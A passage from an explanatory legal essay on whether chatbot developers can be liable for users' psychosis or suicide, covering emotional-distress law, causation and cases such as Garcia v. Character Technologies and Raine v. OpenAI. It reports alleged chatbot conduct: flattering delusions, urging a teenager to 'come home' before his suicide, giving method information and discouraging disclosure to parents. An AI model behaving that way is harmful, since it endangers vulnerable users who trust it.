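*Molien* also covers one kind of harm to relationships. Stephen Molien claimed for loss of consortium, meaning the love, company and support of his wife, and the court allowed the claim even though her injury might have been purely emotional. It accepted that one spouse's psychosis or chronic depression can seriously damage a marriage. A woman whose husband became psychotic through a company's negligence could therefore have a claim of her own in California. The same court had refused three years earlier to let children claim for loss of consortium, so his children would have no such claim, and Walter's friends certainly would not.

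### Outrageous conduct

Intentional infliction of emotional distress is a separate tort with a higher bar. The claimant must show that the defendant's conduct was extreme and outrageous, that the defendant intended to cause severe emotional distress or recklessly disregarded the risk of it, and that the conduct caused such distress. California recognised the tort in 1952, in a case about threats that caused no physical injury. The judges reasoned that outrageous conduct is evidence of real suffering, and often better evidence than a physical symptom.

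The Second Restatement of Torts requires distress "so severe that no reasonable man could be expected to endure it". The Third Restatement keeps the word "severe" for intentional and reckless conduct and requires "serious" emotional harm for negligence. A negligence claimant must also have been in immediate danger of bodily harm, or the negligence must have occurred in an activity or relationship especially likely to cause serious emotional harm, such as delivering news of a death. Neither edition sets a minimum duration or questionnaire score. Judges and jurors decide by comparing the claimant with an imagined reasonable person.

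The outrageousness requirement would defeat most claims by chatbot users. Calling a magnet motor historic is a bad response from a model, but few judges would find the company's conduct "outrageous", which here means roughly intolerable in a civilised society. A claim would be stronger if the company's own tests had shown that a particular persona was driving users to panic and managers had released it anyway. A jury could call that reckless even though the managers did not want anyone to panic.

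### A diagnosis in England but not in Canada

English judges also compensate emotional injury without physical injury, but only if the claimant has a recognised psychiatric illness. The phrase comes from Lord Denning in 1970. Lord Bridge later explained that grief, distress or "any other normal emotion" was not enough. Australian courts follow the same rule.

People who become ill because of someone else's death or injury face further limits. In *Alcock v Chief Constable of South Yorkshire Police*, a case about relatives of people crushed in the Hillsborough football stadium disaster, the House of Lords required a close tie of love and affection with the victim and closeness to the event in time and place. A few years later Lord Hoffmann, a judge in the same court, remarked that in this area "the search for principle was called off in Alcock".

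The UK Supreme Court's *Paul and another v Royal Wolverhampton NHS Trust* (2024) concerned three families whose relatives had died after doctors allegedly failed to diagnose or treat a fatal condition. Two young daughters had seen their father die suddenly in the street. The judges held by six to one that the families could not claim because none had witnessed an accident, meaning an unexpected event that causes injury, or a risk of it, by violent external means. An accident happens at a definite moment, so it is usually clear who was there, whereas a disease can develop over years. The majority also did not think that a doctor's responsibilities included protecting relatives from the sight of a patient's disease. Lord Burrows, dissenting, would have treated the death itself as the relevant event.

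The ruling also means claimants no longer have to show a "sudden shock" to the nervous system or a "horrifying" event, as Mawdesley-Thomas (2024) explains in *Paul (and others) v Royal Wolverhampton NHS Trust (and others)*. Leitch, in *Accidents, Crises, and Events in the Supreme Court*, argues that earlier cases did not require an accident and that the idea of an accident is less certain than the majority suggested. The accident requirement would defeat almost any claim by the relatives of chatbot users, because a man who loses touch with reality over six weeks of conversation looks much more like a patient with an untreated disease than like the victim of a road accident.

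Canadian law no longer requires plaintiffs to prove a medically recognised condition to recover damages for psychological injury. The leading case is the Supreme Court of Canada's *Saadati v. Moorhead* (2017), which arose from a 2005 road accident. Mohsen Saadati was declared mentally incompetent in 2010 and could not testify at his own trial, which undermined the factual basis of a psychiatrist's report on him. The trial judge found no physical injury and did not accept that the psychiatrist had established a psychological one. But Saadati's friends and family described a changed personality and difficulties with thinking, and the judge awarded him $100,000 on their testimony. An appeal court reversed the award because he had not proved a medically recognised condition, but the Supreme Court unanimously restored it.

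Hafeez-Baig and English's *Re-thinking the Requirement for a “Recognisable Psychiatric Illness”* sets out the court's reasons. Justice Brown traced the requirement to "dubious perceptions" of psychiatry and mental illness, such as the belief that mental illness is easy to fake. Someone with a physical injury does not have to show that it belongs to a recognised category, and he saw no principled reason to give people with mental injuries less protection. He called conformity to psychiatric diagnostic manuals legally irrelevant because the manuals were designed to identify conditions, and psychiatrists revise them and disagree about their contents. In his view, judges should look at a claimant's symptoms and their effects, and the ordinary requirements of duty, carelessness and causation would keep out most weak claims.

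Brown still required the disturbance to be "serious and prolonged" and to go beyond the ordinary annoyances, anxieties and fears of life in society. Expert evidence remains useful, and a claimant who brings none takes a risk. Dabiran-Zohoory (2017), in *Saadati v Moorhead, 2017 SCC 28*, thinks the ruling may help people who cannot afford an expert, but asks how judges will tell an ordinary anxiety from one that counts.

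Hafeez-Baig and English make that their main criticism. A diagnosis at least gives a judge something to rely on besides personal impressions of suffering. They concede that the illness requirement excludes people whose distress is well outside ordinary experience but matches no recognised illness, and they doubt that anyone can write a test that identifies this group. They would keep the requirement but let a judge accept a credible expert's opinion that a condition is an illness, even if the diagnostic manuals do not list it yet. This compromise would suit claims about AI-associated psychosis fairly well, since a psychiatrist could describe an unfamiliar pattern of illness before it has an official name.

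Canadian courts also expect claimants to have some toughness. In *Mustapha v. Culligan* (2008), a man became seriously ill after he saw dead flies in a bottle of drinking water. He lost because the company could not have foreseen that a person of ordinary fortitude would react that way. Chatbot developers will point out that most people laugh off a chatbot's flattery. The court added that the rule need not apply strictly to a defendant who knows of the claimant's particular sensitivity. A chatbot often receives far more information about its user than a water company does, so a court may have to decide whether the chatbot's developer "knew" what a user typed about his sleep.

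### Europe's new product law

The European Union's Product Liability Directive 2024/2853 applies to products, expressly including software, that companies put on the market or into service after 9 December 2026. A person who sues under it must prove that the product was defective and caused one of the listed types of damage, but does not have to prove that the company was careless. One listed type is death or personal injury, including "medically recognised damage to psychological health".

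Recital 21, part of the directive's explanatory introduction, explains that the damage must be medically recognised and certified by a medical professional. It must also affect the victim's "general state of health" and potentially require therapy or medical treatment. Courts are to consider, among other things, the World Health Organization's International Classification of Diseases.

The European Law Institute, an independent body of European lawyers, applies these provisions to chatbots in *Liability for Defective Software Under the New EU Product Liability Regime* (June 2026). It reads the directive as excluding anxiety and negative feelings below the medical threshold, along with lost opportunities in life. In its view, the reference to psychological health clarifies the law rather than expands it, and may even make it narrower than the general concept of damage in some member states.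 A person whose distress falls below the medical threshold could still sue for negligence where national law allows it.

The institute also thinks that a companion chatbot offered to consumers would clearly be a product, although the EU's Court of Justice has not yet ruled on how to distinguish software from a service. A chatbot is defective if it lacks the safety the public is entitled to expect. National courts will have to decide, for example, whether people may expect a chatbot not to encourage suicide. An unsafe product is still defective if it comes with a list of warnings. Courts must also consider the specific needs of the product's intended users, so an app for teenagers may have to meet a higher standard. The directive contains presumptions that can help a claimant prove a defect or its effects.

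Recital 21 is stricter than English law in requiring certification, which Saadati did not have. It may be less strict in another respect, because the damage need only be such that it "could" require treatment, so a person who has never had therapy is not excluded for that reason. Courts could use the disease classification as a guide or as a closed list, but a closed list would raise the problem that Justice Brown described.

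### Do the reasons for the limits apply to chatbots?

Rabin (2009) attributes the limits on emotional distress claims partly to practical fears, especially of a flood of lawsuits and crushing liability, and partly to the limits' role in reinforcing social norms. In their judgments, courts repeatedly cite fears of fraud, trivial claims and endless liability.

The judges in *Amaya* worried about fraud because witnesses to a car accident may disagree and nobody can see whether a claimant is really suffering. Chatbot conversations usually leave a log, which can show that a user received a particular reply at 3.12 a.m. after nine hours of conversation. Courts rarely have such detailed evidence of how a defendant treated someone. In the intentional tort, outrageous conduct makes a claim of suffering easier to believe, and a log could partly serve the same purpose. If it shows that a companion app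 spent months telling a lonely man that his family hated him, his claim to have suffered is more credible.

Logs are weaker evidence of the injury. People type things they don't mean, some are writing fiction, and someone who plans to sue could fill a conversation with despair. If courts accepted typed distress as proof, they would encourage the same exaggeration that the court in *Molien* saw in claims of headaches and nausea. Claimants will still need evidence from outside the conversation, such as a dismissal letter or a sister's account. But claimants with back pain are no better off, and courts don't refuse all of their claims. The fear of fraud is a reason to check claims carefully, but it gives little support to rules about impact or danger.

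The fear of trivial claims is better founded. In *Thing*, the majority observed that most people experience emotional distress at some time, whether or not anyone has been negligent. Among hundreds of millions of users, some will be upset every day because a chatbot refused a request, criticised a poem or changed its tone after an update. Only a severity threshold deals with this problem directly. The impact rule tests for physical impact instead, so it would admit a user with mild distress and a minor physical impact but exclude one who spent a month in a psychiatric ward without any physical impact.

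Unlimited liability is the most serious concern, and it arises differently with chatbots. When a careless driver injures a child, judges worry about how many parents, grandparents and neighbours could also claim for distress. A chatbot user has no more people around them than that child does, but a single training decision can affect every user at once. As an invented example, suppose a developer's negligence causes serious, lasting illness in one of every 100,000 users of a chatbot with 500 million users. At $100,000 each, compensating those 5,000 people would cost $500 million, or one dollar per user. Now suppose the same negligence also gives one user in a hundred a bad fortnight, and courts award each of them $1,000. That would add $5 billion and bring the total to eleven dollars per user. A low severity threshold can therefore add far more to the total than the cost of compensating everyone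 who becomes seriously ill.

The court in *Thing* objected to liability "out of all proportion" to the defendant's negligence, and to risks that nobody could insure at an acceptable price. This is a strong reason to spare a driver who looked away for a second, but a weaker reason to spare a company that repeats the same mistake in millions of conversations and earns money from many of them, because the company's liability grows with its conduct. The public will still bear some of the burden, through higher prices or chatbots that refuse to discuss anything painful. That supports a firm severity threshold and limits on claims by relatives, but it does not justify rejecting the claim of a user who became seriously ill because the illness was purely mental.

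### Daniel's case under each test

Suppose a court accepts that the company was careless and that its chatbot caused Daniel's breakdown. In the original story, a psychiatrist admits him to hospital and diagnoses a psychotic illness. In another version, he never sees a doctor, but for eight months he can't work or follow a conversation, and his sister and two colleagues testify that he has changed greatly. The table shows how he would probably fare.

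| Test | Daniel with a diagnosis | Daniel without a doctor |
|---|---|---|
| Physical impact | Fails | Fails |
| Physical symptoms | Might pass, if a court treats the long illness as bodily harm | Might pass, with weaker evidence |
| Zone of danger | Fails, because nothing threatened to injure him physically | Fails |
| Bystander rules | Do not apply, because the injury is his own | Do not apply |
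| Direct victim | Serious enough, but he must show that the company owed him a duty | Probably serious enough, with the same question about duty |
| Intentional infliction | Fails, unless the company's conduct was outrageous and at least reckless | Fails, with the same exception |
| England | Serious enough, but the duty is uncertain | Fails, unless an expert finds a recognised illness |
| Canada | Serious enough | Probably serious enough |
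| EU directive | Qualifying damage, if a doctor certifies it | Fails without medical certification |

His sister would have a weaker claim. If she became depressed after reading the logs, the Californian rules would bar it because she was not present, and the English rules would bar it because there was no accident. Canadian judges have not adopted the English distinction between people injured directly and people injured through someone else, so in Canada she could at least argue that the company owed her a duty.

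Rules that require physical impact or danger would exclude almost every injury a conversation can cause, so they are of little use for counting chatbot harms. That leaves a choice between requiring a diagnosis and requiring a serious and prolonged disturbance, as Canadian law does. The difference may be small in a lawsuit, since a lawyer who thinks a client has a good case will send them to a psychiatrist, but a public register has nobody to arrange that. If it required a diagnosis, it would miss very ill people who can't afford a doctor or, as is common with delusions, don't believe they need one. The Canadian standard would include them if someone who knows them can describe what they can no longer do.

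Walter fails every test in the table because he has no illness and no distress. American courts award damages to husbands and wives for lost companionship, but that doesn't help Walter, who has lost lunch with three old colleagues.

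## How do courts decide whether a chatbot caused an injury?

Daniel's illness is severe enough for many of these tests, but to win he must also prove that the company's carelessness, or a defect in its product, caused it. Judges usually ask whether the injury would have happened anyway. If not, they ask whether its connection to the conduct is close enough to make the defendant pay. The European Law Institute points out that an event can be necessary for the damage without being its legal cause, because national laws add requirements such as foreseeability or directness.

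### But-for cause and substantial factors

Careless conduct is a but-for cause of an injury if the injury would not have happened without it. Jurors in a negligence case have to imagine events without the careless conduct, not without the whole product. They would imagine Daniel talking to the chatbot a careful company would have released, one that corrects his physics and tells him to sleep. If he would have taken the corrections as proof of a conspiracy and ended up in hospital anyway, the company's carelessness did not cause his illness, even if he would have stayed well in a world without chatbots.

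The test gives a strange result when two causes are each enough on their own. Suppose two careless campers start separate fires that merge and burn down a cabin, and either fire alone would have destroyed it. Under the test, neither camper caused the loss, because the cabin would have burned without him. American courts generally hold both responsible. The same problem could arise if Daniel divided his nights between two companies' chatbots, each flattering enough to make him ill by itself.

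In California, where many of the suits against OpenAI are pending, courts ask jurors whether the defendant's conduct was a "substantial factor" in the harm. The state's standard jury instruction defines this as a factor that a reasonable person would think contributed to the harm. It must be more than remote or trivial, but it need not be the only cause. Judges can add that conduct is not a substantial factor if the same harm would have occurred without it, which in most cases amounts to the but-for test.

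In the version of Daniel's story in which he stopped taking lithium, he loses if he would have been just as ill for just as long without the chatbot's replies. If the replies kept him awake and turned a two-week admission into a two-month one, he could claim for the extra weeks.

### Foreseeable harm and vulnerable users

Judges also limit liability to the kinds of harm that the defendant could have foreseen. The company can be liable even if it could not have foreseen the magnets or the letters to three ministries, as long as it could have foreseen that encouraging a sleepless man's delusion could make him ill. It would not be liable to a ministry clerk who tripped over a box of his letters, because that is not a kind of harm it could have foreseen. Each published case of psychosis after heavy chatbot use makes it harder for a developer to argue that the next one was unforeseeable.

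If the kind of injury was foreseeable, the defendant is liable for its full extent, even if the victim was unusually fragile. In the English case *Smith v Leech Brain* (1962), molten metal burned a worker's lip, the burn triggered cancer in tissue that was already abnormal, and he died three years later. His employer had to pay for the death, although most people would have had only a burn.

*Steinhauser v. Hertz* (1970) applied the rule to psychosis. A 14-year-old girl was in a car crash that caused no bodily injuries. Within minutes she began to behave strangely, and doctors later diagnosed schizophrenia. The jurors asked the judge what to do if the crash had triggered her illness but had not been "the cause" of it. The judge gave them little help, and they found against her. A US federal appeals court ordered a new trial because a crash that triggers a latent illness can be a legal cause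 of it. Judge Friendly added that jurors could reduce her damages for the chance that she would have become ill anyway.

Daniel's bipolar disorder would therefore not defeat his claim, though it could considerably reduce his damages. The Canadian rule about ordinary fortitude, under which the man who saw flies in his water lost his case, applies earlier, when judges decide whether the company is liable at all. They consider the claimant's particular fragility only after that, when deciding how much the company owes.

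### When a user dies by suicide

For a long time, courts treated suicide as a free choice that broke the chain of causation. In *Scheffer v. Railroad Company* (1881), a passenger injured in a train collision lost his sanity and killed himself eight months later. The US Supreme Court held that his own act, not the railroad's carelessness, was the proximate cause of his death.

Judges have since made exceptions. Many American courts allow a claim if the defendant's wrong caused a mental illness that left the person unable to control the impulse to kill himself, or if the defendant had custody of him, as a hospital or jail would. English courts have gone further. In *Corr v IBC Vehicles* (2008), a factory worker became severely depressed after a machine badly injured his head, and he killed himself almost six years later. The House of Lords held his employer responsible because the depression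 was a foreseeable result of the accident and had impaired his ability to choose.

Courts also have to decide whether the developer had a duty to prevent the injury. In *Nally v. Grace Community Church* (1988), the Supreme Court of California held that pastors who had counselled a suicidal young man had no legal duty to prevent his death. It worried that such a duty would discourage people from offering informal counselling. A developer could cite *Nally* if its chatbot merely failed to recognise despair. The case helps much less if the chatbot encouraged the suicide, since a defendant can hardly call the suicide an independent cause when its conduct was careless because it created that risk.

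### General causation and the doubling of risk

Lawyers distinguish general causation, whether an exposure can cause a kind of injury, from specific causation, whether it caused this person's injury. Asbestos can cause lung cancer, but a particular smoker who worked with asbestos may have gotten it from smoking. Jurors can learn a lot from a transcript about what happened to Daniel, but it is weaker evidence that talking to a flattering chatbot can make anyone psychotic.

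Claimants often rely on epidemiology, the study of how diseases occur in populations. Suppose that 30 people in a large group of heavy chatbot users have a first psychotic episode within a year, and researchers would have expected 20 in a similar group of non-users. These numbers are invented. The relative risk, or RR, is 30 divided by 20, which is 1.5. Ten of the 30 cases are extra, so if nothing distinguishes the patients from one another, each has a 10 in 30 chance of being one of the extra cases. In general:

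probability of causation = 1 − 1/RR

A relative risk (RR) of 1.5 implies a 33 percent probability that the product caused a given patient's illness. The probability is 50 percent at an RR of 2 and 67 percent at an RR of 3, so a claimant who has only the statistics needs an RR above 2 to reach "more likely than not". Suppose 20 people would have fallen ill without the product. At an RR of 1.5, 30 fall ill. All 30 lose and the company pays nothing, although its product made about ten of them ill. At an RR of 2.1, there would be 42 cases, 22 more than without the product, and all 42 patients could win, including the 20 who would have fallen ill anyway.

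Some legal systems allow proportional liability in certain cases, where the defendant pays a share of the damages equal to the probability that it caused them. Each of the 30 patients would then receive a third of their losses, and the company would pay the equivalent of ten illnesses. That total is roughly right, and the court wouldn't need to identify the ten patients the product harmed, but the company would also compensate the other twenty.

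The doubling rule became influential through lawsuits over Bendectin, a morning sickness drug that parents blamed for birth defects. In *Daubert v. Merrell Dow*, the Ninth Circuit held in 1995 that the parents' statistical evidence had to show that the drug more than doubled the risk. The Supreme Court of New Jersey was more flexible in *Landrigan v. Celotex* (1992), a case about asbestos and colon cancer. It held that a claimant with an RR below 2 could still win if other evidence, such as the absence of other risk factors, made causation more likely in that person's case.

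The New Jersey approach makes more sense for chatbots because the individual evidence can be very detailed. An average RR of 1.5 might combine many users whose chatbots corrected them with a few whose chatbots praised their delusions night after night. Daniel's transcript shows which kind of exposure he had. His medical records could also raise or lower the probability that the chatbot caused his injury, and the lithium would lower it considerably.

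Small studies also give imprecise estimates. Even if the expected number of cases is exactly 20, observing 30 gives a 95 percent confidence interval for the RR of about 1.0 to 2.1. The study is therefore compatible both with almost no effect and with an effect large enough for every patient to win in court.

### Greenland and Robins's objection

The epidemiologists Sander Greenland and James Robins have argued since the 1980s that the formula does not give the probability of causation, even when the RR is exactly right, because it counts only the extra cases. An exposure can also harm people who would have fallen ill anyway, for example by making them ill sooner.

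Suppose that ten of the 20 expected patients would have had their episode in November, but the chatbot brought it on in May. Researchers who count cases over the whole year still find 30, and the RR is still 1.5. Yet the chatbot contributed to 20 of the 30 episodes as they occurred, or 67 percent, and it might have contributed to all of them. A similar problem arises if chatbots protect some people. If companionship prevented five episodes and flattery caused 15, the total would still be 30, but the chatbot would have caused half of them.

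If the relative risk is unbiased, the formula gives a minimum for the average probability of causation, and courts that use it as the best estimate will reject some claims they should accept. Greenland and Robins are right about this, although a judge cannot work out the true figure from their argument. A defendant can fairly reply that bringing an inevitable illness forward by a week is a much smaller injury than causing one and deserves smaller damages, but six extra months of health still have some value.

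Their argument doesn't help when the relative risk itself is wrong. People on the edge of mania sleep less and may talk to chatbots more, so heavy users could have more breakdowns even if chatbots caused none. In that case the formula would overstate the probability of causation.

### Garcia v. Character Technologies

The first prominent American lawsuit over a chatbot and a suicide ended before anyone had to prove causation. Megan Garcia sued Google and the makers of Character.AI, an app where users talk to chatbots that play characters. She alleged that her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer III, became addicted to the app within a couple of months of downloading it in April 2023. He withdrew from his family, left his basketball team and did worse at school. A therapist who didn't know about the app diagnosed anxiety and a disruptive mood disorder, and blamed social media. In February 2024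 his parents took his phone away. He found it five days later and told a chatbot playing a character from *Game of Thrones* that he could come home to her right now. The chatbot urged him to, and he took his own life shortly afterwards.

In May 2025, Judge Anne Conway of the US District Court for the Middle District of Florida let most of the claims in *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc.* go forward. She was deciding a motion to dismiss, so she had to treat the factual allegations as true and ask only whether they made a plausible claim. The order contains no finding that the app caused Sewell's death.

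The companies argued that they owed Sewell no duty. In Florida, a defendant is not liable for a person's suicide unless the defendant had a legal duty to that person, which can arise from taking custody and control of the person. Garcia conceded that the companies did not have physical custody of her son. Conway instead found a duty because the companies had released something that created a foreseeable risk and were in a position to control that risk. The complaint made many allegations that the companies knew of the dangers, including that Google employees had warned that users might "ascribe too much meaning" to a model's text.

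Conway also had to decide whether the app was a product, because strict product liability applies only to products and courts rarely treat ideas or words as products. She allowed the claims so far as they concerned the app's design, such as its failure to check ages and its characters' human mannerisms, but not the ideas in the conversations. She reasoned that the harmful conversations "were only possible because of the alleged design defects". At a trial, Garcia would have had to prove that link for each defect. For example, she would have had to show that an age check would have kept out Sewell, who was 14 and might have lied about his birthday.

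The claim about missing warnings raised a similar issue. Under Florida law, a person who ignored a product's label can't blame the injury on a poor warning. Garcia alleged that she would have kept Sewell off the app if she had known of the dangers. Conway did not require her to show that she had a habit of heeding warnings.

Conway dismissed the claim for intentional infliction of emotional distress. She found that the companies' alleged conduct was not outrageous enough, because Florida courts typically require offensive physical contact and all of Sewell's interactions were through electronic devices. Even outrageous conduct would not have been enough, because the conduct was directed at Sewell and not at his mother, who was suing and was not present when it happened.

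The law professor Eric Goldman wrote in *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed* that early wins like this order might give claimants "false hope". The case did not test this, because the parties agreed to settle in January 2026. JURIST's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide* (2026) reports that the court then dismissed the suit, leaving them 90 days to finalise the agreement or reopen the case. The defendants also settled four other cases, according to Duffy's *Character.AI and Google agree to settle lawsuits over teen mental health harms*. Nolan's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuits over teen suicides* (2026) reports that the defendants did not disclose the terms and that the filings contained no admission of liability.

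Character.AI filed for bankruptcy in October 2026 and blamed "significant legal, regulatory, and operational headwinds" in a statement (quoted in Dupré, 2026, *Google-Tied AI Startup Once Valued at a Billion Dollars Declares Bankruptcy*). A bankruptcy filing normally pauses lawsuits against an American company, so anyone still suing it may wait a long time for a ruling on causation. Neither the settlements nor the bankruptcy is good evidence that the app caused the deaths. Companies settle weak claims as well as strong ones to avoid the expense and publicity of a trial.

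### Raine and the San Francisco cases

Matthew and Maria Raine sued OpenAI in San Francisco in August 2025, after their 16-year-old son Adam died by suicide that April. They allege that ChatGPT encouraged his suicidal thoughts, gave him information about methods and dissuaded him from telling his parents. They also allege that OpenAI's systems had flagged 377 of his messages for self-harm content. If that is true, it would be difficult for the company to argue that the danger was unforeseeable.

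In its November 2025 answer, OpenAI denied that ChatGPT caused Adam's death. It argued that his injuries resulted at least in part from his misuse of the product, that he had suicidal thoughts for years before he used ChatGPT, and that the chatbot directed him more than 100 times to seek help.

The boy's earlier suicidal thoughts are relevant to but-for cause, because a jury could conclude that he would have died even without ChatGPT. They don't defeat a claim that ChatGPT made his condition worse, since a defendant is liable for the harm it causes even if the victim was unusually vulnerable. Misuse generally relieves a manufacturer of liability only if it was unforeseeable, and it was foreseeable that teenagers in despair would write about it to a chatbot. The referrals could support either side, because they may show that the product responded responsibly or that it repeatedly detected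 a crisis and continued the conversation. Jurors would need to see what the chatbot wrote between referrals.

Other suits followed, and by June 2026 more than 20 were pending against OpenAI, according to *The lawsuits that could give AI its Big Tobacco moment* (Stan, 2026). California has grouped some of them in San Francisco as the *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases*. This lets one judge manage the issues they share, which could include whether a chatbot can cause psychosis at all. But each claimant must still prove what happened to them.

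In October 2026, Tech Justice Law (2026), an advocacy organisation that represents claimants, announced three more suits, which it expected to join the group. One concerns Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old from Lebanon who died by suicide after about three months of conversations with ChatGPT. His family alleges that the chatbot, unprompted, led him into philosophical discussions that convinced him that life was suffering and death was freedom. His father said in KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight* (2026) that the words "eudaimonia" and "flourishing" came up 32 times in three sessions. His lawyers say he had no history of mental illness and that police found no family or emotional cause.

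That last allegation is an attempt to prove causation by elimination. It would be more convincing if investigators had looked hard for other causes, but teenagers often hide distress from their families, which weakens it. The transcripts may be better evidence, particularly if they show Mathias's views changing in response to what ChatGPT wrote.

Mariah Hill and Garrett Works, the claimants in the other two suits, are alive. They allege that months of psychological manipulation by ChatGPT caused what their lawyers call "AI-induced psychosis", a term that already includes the causal claim they have to prove. Their cases are closer to Daniel's than any suit over a death is, and they would test both the severity rules for purely mental injury and the scientific evidence for general causation.

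As of early December 2026, no verdict or final judgment appears to have held a chatbot developer liable for a user's suicide or mental illness. KQED wrote on 1 December that the San Francisco families did not yet know whether OpenAI could be held legally responsible.

### The verdict against Meta and YouTube

A jury has decided a similar question about social media. In *K.G.M. v. Meta*, a young woman claimed that Instagram and YouTube had addicted her as a child and damaged her mental health. Her case was a bellwether, a test trial that helps lawyers judge the value of related claims, in a Los Angeles proceeding that combined more than 1,900 lawsuits. TikTok and Snap settled before the trial. In March 2026 the jury found Meta and YouTube liable for negligent design and failure to warn, and found their negligence to be a substantial factor in her harm. It awarded $3 million in compensatory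 damages and assigned 70 percent of the responsibility to Meta and 30 percent to YouTube.

The jurors heard that the plaintiff had started using YouTube at six and Instagram at nine, and she testified that her use had taken over her life. Her lawyers showed them internal company documents and called an addiction psychiatrist. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, and Adam Mosseri, the head of Instagram, also testified. Mosseri distinguished problematic use from clinical addiction. Meta blamed her difficult home life and stressed that none of her therapists had identified social media as the cause of her problems. YouTube argued that she had spent little time on the features she complained about.

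The substantial-factor test helped the plaintiff because she did not have to show that the apps were the only cause or the main one. Jurors could accept that her home life had hurt her and still find that the apps had contributed. But the verdict is a finding about one person. It does not establish how often Instagram causes depression, and it does not justify recording the other 1,900 claims as proven harms.

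The cases that followed have resolved little. A Florida teenager withdrew his suit against Meta five days before trial (Law360, *Teen Drops Meta Mental Health Suit Ahead Of Bellwether Trial*), and a girl with another test case withdrew hers in August (Claims Journal, *Teen Drops Lawsuit Against Meta, Google and Snap Ahead of Trial*, 2026). Meta then settled with the next Los Angeles claimant during jury selection, which left Snap as the only defendant facing trial (Law360, *Meta Settles With Mental Harm Plaintiff On Eve Of LA Trial*).

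Someone suing a chatbot company would have some advantages over K.G.M. She had to separate the effects of features such as endless scrolling from those of other people's posts, because American law broadly protects platforms from liability for what others post. A chatbot's replies come from the company's own model, and the log preserves them. But K.G.M. had used the apps for most of her childhood, while some chatbot users fell ill within weeks. A short exposure makes it easier to compare the person before and after, but also raises the suspicion that the illness began before the chatbot use.

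### Europe's presumptions

The EU's new product liability directive lets judges presume a defect or a causal link in certain circumstances. The company can then try to rebut the presumption.

A court presumes that a product is defective if the company fails to disclose evidence after a court order, if the claimant shows that the product broke mandatory safety rules meant to prevent that kind of damage, or if the product obviously malfunctioned in ordinary or foreseeable use. The European Law Institute notes that the last presumption requires some idea of what the product should never do. A chatbot that tells a suicidal child how to kill themselves has fairly clearly malfunctioned. It is harder to say whether one that calls a magnet motor historic has malfunctioned, because chatbots are partly meant to encourage people.

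If the claimant has established a defect and the damage is of a kind "typically consistent" with it, the court presumes that the defect caused the damage. This could help Daniel only if someone had shown that psychosis is a typical result of sycophancy, so he would still need evidence of general causation.

Another presumption may be more useful to the claimant. A court can presume a defect or a causal link if the claimant shows that it is likely but faces excessive difficulty in proving it, especially because the matter is technically or scientifically complex. A claimant who would need access to a company's training records to explain a model's behaviour has a good argument that the difficulty is excessive. Much will depend on how judges read "likely". If they take it to mean more likely than not, the presumption adds little to the ordinary standard of proof in many countries.

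European judges already had some freedom to infer causation from circumstances. In a 2017 case about a hepatitis B vaccine and multiple sclerosis, the EU's Court of Justice held that when medical research neither establishes nor rules out a link, national courts may rely on evidence such as timing, the absence of a personal or family history of the disease, and a significant number of similar reports. The Court refused to allow a fixed rule that such facts always prove causation. That was wise because when a product has hundreds of millions of users, many will become ill while using it from causes unrelated to the product, and some of them will have no family history of their illness.

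These presumptions don't settle what happens when the harm depends on the user's own decision. The European Law Institute gives the example of an AI system that suggests suicide to a user, who then acts on the suggestion and may also have been bullied at school or online. The directive leaves such cases to national law, so families with similar claims could get different outcomes in different member states.

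The institute also cites a principle, from a 2020 study of software liability, that a person's foreseeable reaction to software is part of how the software operates. Under this principle, Daniel's decision to stay up all night would not break the chain of causation, because a chatbot that praises every message will foreseeably keep some people typing. The principle excludes harm that comes only from displayed content, such as advice in a video or an e-book. A chatbot's reply is content too, but the software composes it for one person in response to what he has just typed, so it is better classed as part of how the software operates.

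## What can case reports and health records prove about chatbots and psychosis?

A court deciding whether chatbots can cause psychosis will want medical evidence. So far, most of that evidence comes from case reports, in which doctors describe single patients, and from searches of hospital records. Drug-safety reviewers have worked with the same kinds of evidence for decades and have systems for grading how likely it is that a drug caused one patient's symptoms.

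### How reviewers grade a suspected drug reaction

Suppose a woman comes out in a rash four days after she starts an antibiotic. The drug may have caused it, or she may have caught a virus. *Causality, Severity, Preventability and Predictability Assessments Scales for Adverse Drug Reactions* (Manjhi, Singh and Kumar, 2024) describes the two systems that reviewers use most. In one of them, the WHO-UMC system (World Health Organization and Uppsala Monitoring Centre, Sweden), a reviewer reads the whole case and picks a category. A reaction is "possible" if the timing is reasonable but a disease or another drug could also explain it. It is "probable" if the timing is reasonable, other explanations are unlikely, and the patient's response to stopping the drug makes clinical sense. It is "certain" only if nothing else can explain it and it is a specific, recognised medical phenomenon. It is "unlikely"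 if the timing is improbable and other explanations are plausible. Two further categories are for reports that need more data and reports that nobody can judge.

Reviewers call stopping the drug "dechallenge" and giving it again "rechallenge." If the rash fades when the woman stops the antibiotic and returns when she resumes it, a virus becomes a poor explanation. Doctors rarely repeat a dangerous exposure on purpose, but patients sometimes repeat it themselves.

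The Naranjo scale replaces the overall judgment with ten questions and adds up the scores for the answers. A total of 9 or more means "definite", 5 to 8 "probable", 1 to 4 "possible", and 0 or less "doubtful". Timing, return of the reaction when the drug is resumed, and the absence of other causes earn the most points, two each. The questions about a placebo and blood levels of the drug don't apply to chatbots, so a chatbot case can score at most 11 of the usual 13 points.

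### Grading two patients

Pierre, Gaeta and colleagues (2025), in *You're Not Crazy*, describe Ms A, a 26-year-old medical professional with no history of psychosis. She took venlafaxine, an antidepressant, and methylphenidate, a stimulant, for attention deficit hyperactivity disorder (ADHD). After a "36-hour sleep deficit" while on call, she began using ChatGPT. Over another sleepless night, she pressed it to help her find a digital version of her brother, who had died three years earlier. The chatbot warned that it could never replace him, but it also listed traces he had left online and told her she was "at the edge of something". Hours later, she was admitted to hospital, agitated and convinced that she could communicate with her brother. Doctors stopped the methylphenidate and gave her antipsychotics, and the delusions resolved within a week.

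Her outpatient psychiatrist then stopped the antipsychotic and restarted the methylphenidate, and she started using ChatGPT again. Three months later, after losing sleep on a flight, she again believed she was in contact with her brother and spent three more days in hospital.

*Substance-induced manic psychosis in which delusions were corroborated by a chatbot* (Shah and Morrin, 2026) describes the second patient, a man in his thirties, as having mania brought on by drugs. At a party he had taken about ten grams of dried magic mushrooms, along with ketamine, cocaine and alcohol. He then slept a total of about five hours over six nights and talked to ChatGPT at length about what he believed was a spiritual awakening. It told him that he had "completed Level 1 of Enlightenment" and that his brain was "finally unboxed". Doctors detained him, gave him an antipsychotic and sleeping pills, and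 wrote "no ChatGPT" into his care plan. He improved over two weeks.

The published details are enough to score both cases on the Naranjo scale.

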